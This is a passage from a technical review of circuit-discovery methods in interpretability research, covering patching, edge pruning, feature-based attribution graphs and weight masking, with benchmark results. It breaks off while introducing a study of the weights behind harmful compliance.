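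Relevance patching treats neurons similarly. Many models use GELU neurons, which multiply their input $x$ by a number $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1 that grows with $x$. The GELU curve reaches its lowest point near $x = -0.75$, where its slope is about zero and $\Phi(x)$ is about 0.23. If patching raises $x$ from there to 1, the neuron's output rises by about 1.0. The ordinary gradient predicts no change. Relevance patching, which holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed at 0.23, predicts a rise of 0.4, which is closer but still well short. For the simpler neuron in the earlier example, the two methods give identical estimates.

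Relevance patching can nevertheless improve estimates greatly over a whole model. On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, the correlation between estimated and true effects for the MLPs of GPT-2 Large was 0.006 with the gradient and 0.956 with relevance patching. Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in all eight models tested, though the gains for attention outputs were smaller. It also requires a researcher to choose suitable rules for each type of model. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used relevance patching to find neurons involved in matching verbs to their subjects. They treated its scores as hypotheses, which they tested by intervening on the top-ranked neurons.

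### Learning which edges to keep

A gradient score judges each edge separately, and ACDC never reconsiders an edge after removing it. Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues introduced, adjusts all the edges together. It leaves the model's weights alone and gives the edge from component *j* to component *i* a mask value $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. The input to component *i* is then

$$\sum_{j}\Big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\Big)$$

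where $y_j$ is the earlier component's output in the masked model and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the partner prompt. Gradient descent changes the masks to bring the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the number of edges down towards a target. At the end the program rounds every mask to 0 or 1. The same recipe works for masks over individual weights.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on IOI sentences from 30 templates. Each method removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. With 200 prompts, Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes, and ACDC reached 0.92 in five hours. EAP took 21 seconds but scored 3.47, which is worse than the 0.69 that choosing between the two names at random would give. With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning was again the most accurate. It was also the fastest, because the researchers kept its number of training steps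 fixed.

They also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate logical expressions built from *True*, *False*, *and*, *or* and *not*. A circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.25% correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. Finding the circuit took 32 H100 GPUs, partly because masking edges requires storing every component's output separately instead of keeping one running sum. The circuit was still too large to interpret in full, and the team examined only one small region of it.

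| Method | Passes for each prompt pair | Largest model in the studies discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one forward per edge | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters |
| EAP | two forward, one backward | Llama-3.1, 8 billion |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | about five forward, five backward | Llama-3.1, 8 billion |
| Relevance patching | two forward, one backward | Qwen2, 7 billion |
| Edge Pruning | about three forward, one backward, at every training step | CodeLlama, 13 billion |

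### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Syed and colleagues judged circuits by their overlap with hand-found ones, and Bhaskar and colleagues by how well they reproduced the model's predictions. EAP did well on the first test and poorly on the second. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same terms. It has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states, and school science questions from the ARC test. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each used on the tasks it can do. MIB also includes a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so researchers can check the edges a method finds directly against the correct ones.

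For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. The full model scores 1. A circuit can score more than 1, for instance by leaving out heads like the negative name movers. Each method supplies circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, where *k* is the fraction of edges kept, and two scores summarise the results:

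$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds the parts of the model that help with the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely the circuits match the model, including the parts that hurt performance, and is best at 0. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, its CPR would be an excellent 1.5, but its CMD would be a mediocre 0.5.

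EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both scores. Its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking of edges. The harder ARC questions were more difficult to localise, and plain EAP had the best CMD on them, at 0.18. Methods that select whole heads and MLPs did badly because selecting one adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit. The comparison did not include ACDC or Edge Pruning. Another method that learns masks over edges was competitive on CMD but needed too much memory for the larger models.

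Patching every edge exactly was not always better than estimating the effects. Exact patching had the lowest CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for exact patching because it is so slow. They also note that the effect of removing one edge may poorly predict the effect of removing many together. So although the main evidence for relevance patching is its close match with single-part patching, that match doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

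*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two forms of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, which raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 with EAP-IG alone to 2.43. Another team recalculated the EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign. Together with a better selection rule, this lowered CMD on the same task from 0.03 to 0.02, but on the multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 the team's CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG. CMD scores for IOI in GPT-2 small are now so close to zero that the task no longer separates the leading methods very well.

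The backup heads in the IOI circuit are still hard for any method that scores parts separately. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that when they patched each group of heads by itself, the backup name movers had a larger effect than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). Their method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads together. It gives every head an adjustable score, draws sets according to those scores, and raises the scores of heads in sets that have large effects. The sets start large and shrink during training. JuntaLearner can also hold some later heads at their original values so that they cannot compensate. When effects were measured with those heads held fixed, the name movers had the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60). The team ran JuntaLearner on models up to Llama-3.1 8B, and on the benchmark's public test its CMD was better than that of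 the released circuits from another 2026 method, Matryoshka Attribution.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticise the benchmark's scores. CPR favours circuits that exceed the full model's performance. Both scores weight every percentage point of edges equally, so half of each score comes from circuits that keep more than half of the model's edges, where almost any ranking does well. They propose a summary score that gives more weight to small circuits.

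## What changes when circuits are built from learned features?

A circuit made of attention heads describes what those heads do on one task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that heads and whole MLPs play many unrelated roles across ordinary text, so knowing that a head matters on one prompt doesn't help much in predicting what it will do on another. Single neurons are smaller, but they often play many unrelated roles too. Many researchers therefore now learn a set of features from the model's activations and use those as nodes instead of the model's own components.

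### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

$$x = b + \sum_i a_i(x)\,\varphi_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

The feature directions $\varphi_i$ and activations $a_i(x)$ are as before, *b* is a constant vector, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part the SAE fails to reproduce. Training makes this error small while penalising the total activation, so most features have zero activation on any one input.

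In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They treated each feature and error term as a node and estimated its effect with integrated gradients. They tested subject-verb agreement in phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be *does*, not *do*. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

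For sentences like the one about the athlete, they also drew a circuit small enough to read, with 86 nodes, but its faithfulness was only 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others mark the start of the clause between the subject and the verb, and others promote a singular or plural verb. The error terms accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and deleting those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so some of the computation ran through nodes that nobody could interpret.

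Features can still be useful for editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data where gender predicted the profession perfectly. After they removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to the profession, the classifier's accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

### Transcoders

SAEs can list the features present before and after an MLP, but they don't explain how the MLP turns one set into the other. Each feature is spread over many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching may show that this feature activates a later feature on one prompt, but not whether English surnames would activate the later feature on another.

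Their solution is to replace the MLP. A transcoder takes the vector *x* that enters the MLP and computes

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature *i*. Training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

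An SAE learns to reproduce its own input, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The transcoder is itself an MLP, much wider than the original, and a sparsity penalty in its training loss keeps most of its neurons, or features, inactive at any one time.

Each feature has an encoder vector $e_i$, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Because the residual stream is a sum, feature *i* contributes to the input of a feature *j* in a later layer, at the same token, the amount

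$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i(x)$ depends on the text. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is fixed once training ends, so researchers can study it without running any prompts. They can also multiply an encoder vector by the embedding of every token to see which tokens activate the feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top results were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, which are mostly endings of Polish surnames. Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

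### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, turned transcoders into a method for tracing how a model answers one particular prompt. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The procedure has five steps:

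1. Replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Freeze the attention fractions, and the scaling factors in layer normalisation, at their values on this prompt.
3. Add error nodes that supply the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction. On this prompt, the replacement now matches the original model exactly.
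4. Calculate the effect of each active feature *s* on each later feature *t*, which is $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Freezing makes the fourth step simple because the only nonlinear functions left are the features' thresholds. The input to a feature is then the sum of its incoming edges in the resulting attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, but pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

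The error nodes are needed because the transcoder alone only roughly approximates the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested an 18-layer research model on prompts that it completed correctly but without great confidence. When they replaced the MLPs with the transcoder and did not add the errors back, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the prompts.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut alongside this two-step route. They checked the graph by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model's output changed to other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching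 prompt about Oakland, the output became "Sacramento".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its published examples come from those successes. Some failures are due to missing features. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which stand for what the features fail to capture, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Others occur because the graphs show only active features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when it recognizes a famous name. A graph of a correct answer would leave these features out, although the answer depends on their being inactive.

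### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing attention also removes part of the explanation. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts *Sally* because *Sally* appeared earlier, but it omits the matching step that makes an induction head work. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

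Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added the missing part in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score is the product of a query and a key. If SAEs split the residual stream at both positions into features, the score splits into pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k,l} a_k(x_i)\,a_l(x_j)\,(W_Q\varphi_k)\cdot(W_K\varphi_l) + \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

Each term shows how much a pair of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position, raises or lowers the score. The team also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge. To keep the number of routes manageable, they placed SAEs at every layer, so that no edge could pass through a chain of heads. The drawback is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear.

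In the Aunt Sally example, heads at the first *Sally* attend to *Aunt* because "first name" features pair with "title before a name" features. These heads add the information that *Sally* is an aunt's name. At the second *Aunt*, other heads attend to *Sally* partly because it is a name and partly because of that added information. When the researchers removed the information from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating *Sally* and predicted common names for aunts instead. This matching is looser than the exact token matching in the textbook induction head. The analysis did not cover positional information, which probably matters too.

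The method also revealed an unexpected way that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attend strongly when the stated colour fits *banana*, and others when it clashes. The model does not clearly work out the colour first and then compare it. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

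Attention scores only partly explain where a head attends. Positions compete for attention, so a full account must also explain why the head ignored the others. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important cases of this competition. The scores can also be split without SAEs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the shared space of queries and keys directly into a few interpretable parts.

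### Weights between features, and interference

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. To describe a model on all prompts, researchers would like to read the fixed weights between features. For a cross-layer transcoder, the direct weight from feature *s* to feature *t* is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what *s* writes at layer $\ell$, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers where the two features read. Researchers call this a virtual weight, because it is a product of vectors and not a number stored in the model. Influence between tokens also passes through the output and value matrices of attention heads.

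Most virtual weights are hard to interpret because superposition gives almost every pair of features a nonzero weight. Suppose a feature for chess openings has a large weight to a feature for tax law. If the tax feature stays well below its threshold whenever the chess feature is active, the weight never affects the output. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a "say a game name" feature, many led to features with no clear connection to games. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding this interference was their main reason for studying single prompts.

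One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large sample of text. This removed many of the odd connections to the game feature. But it can also give high scores to pairs with tiny weights that happen to occur together. And if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the score is zero however important the connection is.

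Another remedy is to look only at features that are active on a narrow task. For addition, this made most of the connections readable. It also showed why an intermediate step is necessary. Suppose a feature received its input directly from the two numbers being added, as the sum of one amount for each number. Its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 would then have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, so if it were active on both sums that equal 5, it would also be active on at least one of the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids this with intermediate features for particular pairs of digits. One is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and it feeds features for results ending in 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36+59 made the model answer 98 instead of 95.

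Discarding the small weights does not work either, even outside toy models. For a 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability series, researchers measured how individual virtual weights in a trained transformer affect the loss and found helpful and harmful weights at every size.

### Does the graph describe the original model?

The original MLP weights do not appear in any of these formulas and affect the graph only through the outputs that the transcoder learned to copy. Bushnaq and colleagues object that this makes it hard to relate the graph to the parameters that do the computing, and therefore hard to edit those parameters or predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar text. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different steps.

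Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent how a model reaches its answer, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to much later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested this in a small logical model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations that gave the same answers. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case in their own work. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over many layers. The cross-layer transcoder moved the Copenhagen features to the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid this interaction.

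The Anthropic team replies that a graph is a hypothesis that must be tested on the original model. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. The team also made the same changes to the activations of the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. These results support short stretches of a graph more than long chains.

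The interventions in the case studies are a coarser check. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and picked the layer where the effect was largest. The intervention method itself guaranteed some of the predicted effects on other features, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer. The switch to "Sacramento" is therefore good evidence that a representation of the state influences the answer, but weaker evidence for each edge in between. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to split the original weights into parts, which they have compared with transcoder features.

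### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Small circuits may not require learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Those comparisons treated the entries of the MLP's final output as neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues used the longer list of values inside the MLP, before its second matrix. They suggest that these values work better because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which encourages features to align with single neurons.

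This made the circuits about 100 times smaller on the agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues used, now run on Llama 3.1 8B. Switching from integrated gradients to relevance patching closed the remaining gap with SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them removed it almost completely.

The team also repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 by hand using automatically written descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into the same kinds of groups as in Claude, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer as expected. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

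Building circuits from neurons avoids part of the replacement-model objection because there is no reconstruction error and each neuron has its own weights in the MLP's matrices. A list of neurons therefore also identifies some of the original weights. Relevance patching simplifies the model to calculate its scores, but Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the unmodified model.

A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to understand. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer features scored well above neurons on automated measures of interpretability. Arora and colleagues reply that this comparison only set weakly active neurons to zero, and that nobody had tried putting neurons through the same tracing procedure. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It has even more connections, with about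 100,000 edges needed to preserve just over 80% of the agreement behaviour. Some circuits may be much simpler. Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1b carry most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

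## Can a circuit be cut out by switching off individual weights?

Even a circuit of 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B contains many weights, because it keeps all of each neuron's thousands of weights. A finer search keeps or deletes each weight separately, using the weight mask $m$ defined earlier. If the model can still do the task with all but a few weights set to zero, those weights are a candidate for the circuit. But there are so many possible masks that the search may put together a mechanism the original model never used.

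### How to learn a mask

Nobody can try every mask, and gradient descent cannot directly adjust values that jump between 0 and 1. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, got around this by giving each weight an adjustable score $l_i$ and freezing the weights themselves. The function $\sigma(l) = 1/(1+e^{-l})$ turns the score into a probability of keeping the weight, which starts at 0.9. Each training step then works as follows:

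1. Draw two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 for each weight, and compute a soft gate $s_i = \sigma\big((l_i - \log(\log U_1/\log U_2))/\tau\big)$, where the constant $\tau$ controls how sharp the gate is.
2. Round the gate, so that $m_i = 1$ if $s_i > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. This keeps the weight with probability exactly $\sigma(l_i)$.
3. Run the masked model on examples of the task and calculate the loss.
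4. Update the scores by gradient descent, treating the rounding step as if it had left $s_i$ unchanged.

The rounding matters because a gate of 0.4 would shrink a weight instead of keeping or deleting it, and a network with rescaled weights may compute something new. But rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so no gradient would reach the scores without the pretence in the last step, known as the straight-through estimator. In a common form, the whole objective is

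$$\min_{l}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(x;\,m\odot\theta),\,y\big)\right] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_i \sigma(l_i)$$

The first term is the average error on the task's dataset $D$, and the second is the expected fraction of weights kept. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much error is acceptable in return for a smaller subnetwork. For one example, the gradient that the error sends to a score is

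$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i} \approx \theta_i\,g_i\,\frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{\tau}$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss for the masked weight $m_i\theta_i$. If keeping the weight lowers the loss, $\theta_i g_i$ is negative and the score rises. The penalty pushes every score down, so a weight survives only if it helps enough. At the end, the program keeps the weights whose probability is above one half.

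### From lottery tickets to subnetworks with a function

Interest in such subnetworks grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. It holds that a network contains small subnetworks that can learn the task by themselves if their weights are reset to their starting values. Frankle and Carbin found these "winning tickets" by repeatedly training a network and deleting the weights closest to zero. The hypothesis is about which subnetworks can learn, a question that also comes up in theories of how copying circuits form. It doesn't identify what any part of a trained network does.

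Csordás and colleagues used masks to study that second question. They trained a network to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, and learned one mask for each operation. The two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. In a simple feedforward network, the addition subnetwork alone tended to add the numbers even when given multiplication problems.

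Another network had to calculate both $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The team gave the feedforward version one pair at a time, so a single adder could have handled both. But deleting the weights in the mask for $a+b$ cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on $c+d$ stayed at 94%, so the network had learned addition separately for each pair. The team found that other kinds of network also failed to reuse weights in this way, and suggests that routing different inputs to a shared module is hard to learn.

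Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, applied masks to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers often test whether a model represents something, such as parts of speech, by training a small classifier on its activations. But a powerful classifier may learn the task itself instead of showing what the model already represents. Cao and colleagues replaced most of the classifier with a mask over BERT, though they still trained a final output layer. In their main experiments the mask switched whole neurons on and off, but they also tried masking units of other sizes, from single weights to entire matrices. One on-off choice for each of 72 matrices was enough for high accuracy at labelling parts of speech and at parsing, which means working out which words depend on which. Their method, subnetwork probing, is still in use, for example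 in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025).

A harder case is a single task with two parts. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In the other three, one shape was both inside another and touching it. A network could learn a template for the whole arrangement, or check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers. If it checks them separately, the weights selected by a mask trained for "inside" should be enough to find the odd picture when it breaks the "inside" rule, but not when it breaks only the "touching" rule. Deleting those weights should have the opposite effect.

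Lepori and colleagues call this structural compositionality. They found it, to varying degrees, in image networks and in a small version of BERT trained on grammatical agreement. Some networks had a separate subnetwork for one part of the task but not the other. Pretrained language models developed separate subnetworks more reliably than those trained from scratch, but pretraining made no clear difference for image networks.

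### DiscoGP prunes weights and edges together

A weight mask can remove most of a model's weights without making its computational graph much simpler. Yu and colleagues learned a mask for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small that kept 1.87% of the weights, but these were spread over 93.6% of the nodes, and every edge remained. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models in which most weights are zero.

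Yu and colleagues instead learn the weight mask $m_\theta$ and the edge mask $m_E$ together, in a method called DiscoGP. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The sparsity term is the average probability of keeping a weight plus the average probability of keeping an edge. The other two are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} = -\sum_x \log p_m(\hat y\,|\,x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_x\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log p_{1-m}(y_k\,|\,x)$$

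Here $\hat y$ is the full model's answer, so the subnetwork learns to copy the model, including its mistakes. The mask $1-m$ keeps only the weights that $m$ removes. The completeness term is lowest when the network with only these weights gives all $K$ possible answers the same probability, so it penalises leaving useful weights out of the circuit.

The team tested DiscoGP on grammatical agreement, IOI and simple facts such as the capital of Canada:

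| Task | What the mask covers | Weights kept | Edges kept | Accuracy of subnetwork | Accuracy of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | weights | 3.21% | 100% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| | edges | 100% | 2.87% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| | both | 3.08% | 2.98% | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| IOI | weights | 1.87% | 100% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| | edges | 100% | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| | both | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |
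| Facts | weights | 3.58% | 100% | 98.2% | 0.68% |
| | edges | 100% | 3.15% | 96.6% | 0.34% |
| | both | 3.25% | 2.09% | 98.5% | 0.31% |

Pruning both weights and edges matched or beat the accuracy of pruning only one of them, and usually kept fewer weights and edges. The resulting subnetworks work with everything else set to zero. To support their objection to patching, Yu and colleagues also reported that, for IOI, the activations on a prompt and on its partner had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 along each edge, compared with 0.597 for a prompt and an unrelated sentence.

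Yu and colleagues also compared masks for related tasks. The masks for gender and number agreement in pronouns shared 18% of their combined edges but only 0.9% of their combined weights. They conjecture that edges direct the computation while weights store the information each task needs. But two random masks that each keep 3% of the weights would overlap by about 1.5%, so 0.9% is weak evidence of any sharing. Masks for different versions of determiner-noun agreement (*this book*, *these books*) overlapped more, at 5–6% of weights.

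Chen and colleagues call DiscoGP's reported results the state of the art but use only its edge masks, which are easier to analyse mathematically. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies the full method to models that process sound.

### Random networks also contain good subnetworks

All these results depend on the assumption that a subnetwork that can perform a task is the part of the model responsible for it. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) showed why that assumption is risky in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*. They gave an image network, Wide ResNet-50, random weights and left them unchanged, then learned a score for each weight and kept the top 30% in each layer. The resulting subnetwork correctly classified 73.3% of photographs on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. ResNet-34, which has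 slightly more weights than the subnetwork, reached the same accuracy after ordinary training.

A random network has no mechanism for recognising photographs, so the search for a mask must have created one. This makes choosing which weights to keep a way of training a network. Ramanujan and colleagues explain that a suitable mask can exist because a network has so many subnetworks. If a randomly chosen subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of working as well as a trained network, the probability that none of $S$ subnetworks does is roughly $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as $S$ grows.

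Masking random weights can also produce a working translation model. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, learned several masks over one layer of random weights and used each masked copy as a different layer of the model. With pretrained embeddings, the model reached 98% of a trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92% on another.

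The objection is more serious for weights than for edges. A model has many more weights, so a weight mask has far more freedom to fit whatever task the experimenter chooses. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights outside its embeddings, and there are roughly $2^{12{,}000{,}000}$ ways to keep 2% of them. It has 32,500 edges, and there are about $2^{4{,}600}$ ways to keep 2% of those.

Circuits are much sparser than the best subnetworks found in randomly weighted networks, which weakens the objection. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results when they kept 30–70% of the weights, and their worst when they kept very few or nearly all. The number of possible subnetworks is largest when about half the weights are kept. DiscoGP keeps only 2–3%, but choosing between two names is a far easier task than classifying photographs, so a much smaller subnetwork might be enough.

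### How well do the controls work?

The most direct control is to learn a mask for the same task in a random network. Cao and colleagues did this twice, once with only BERT's layers reset to random values and once with its word embeddings reset as well:

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
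| Finding names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

For parsing, the large gap shows that the mask depends heavily on what BERT learned in training. For part-of-speech tagging, the gap is only six points when the embeddings stay intact. A word's part of speech can often be identified from the word alone, so the embeddings and the trained output layer can do most of the tagging, and a high score is weak evidence about BERT's layers.

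In trained BERT, the masks for parts of speech were concentrated in lower layers than those for parsing, and the masks for names were in higher layers than either. In the version with random layers, the masks were spread evenly across layers.

However, a random network is not an entirely fair comparison, because a trained network's components may be easier to combine into a new mechanism. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers taught a trained image network new tasks just by learning masks over its frozen weights. The network had never learned those tasks, so the masks can't have isolated existing mechanisms for them. A mask that works in a trained model but fails in a random one could therefore still be creating a mechanism that the trained model didn't already have.

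A more direct test is to delete the weights that the search selected. If the search built a new mechanism from weights the model wasn't using for the task, the original mechanism should remain intact and performance should hardly change. A large drop is evidence that the model was using at least some of the deleted weights. Other abilities also have to survive, because deleting weights that every task needs would cause a drop too. The double-addition network passes both parts of the test. A real circuit can fail it if the model has a backup, as GPT-2 small does for its name movers.

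Lepori and colleagues combined the two controls by repeating their tests on random networks. All but three of their results differed significantly from what a random network gives, so the evidence for separate subnetworks holds in most of their cases. The exceptions include the apparent subnetwork for counting shapes.

The removal test is less independent for DiscoGP, because the completeness term trains the mask so that the weights left after the circuit is removed perform at chance. Their score of 49.2% on IOI shows that they no longer solve the task, but it partly reflects this training objective. The circuit could also include a few weights that the original mechanism needs, so that removing them breaks it, while doing the task in a different way.

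### Weights behind harmful answers

The largest models in this line of work come from an April 2026 study that relies on removal alone. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that chat models need in order to comply with harmful requests. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They did not learn a mask. Instead they calculated a score for each weight $W$ from the intact model:

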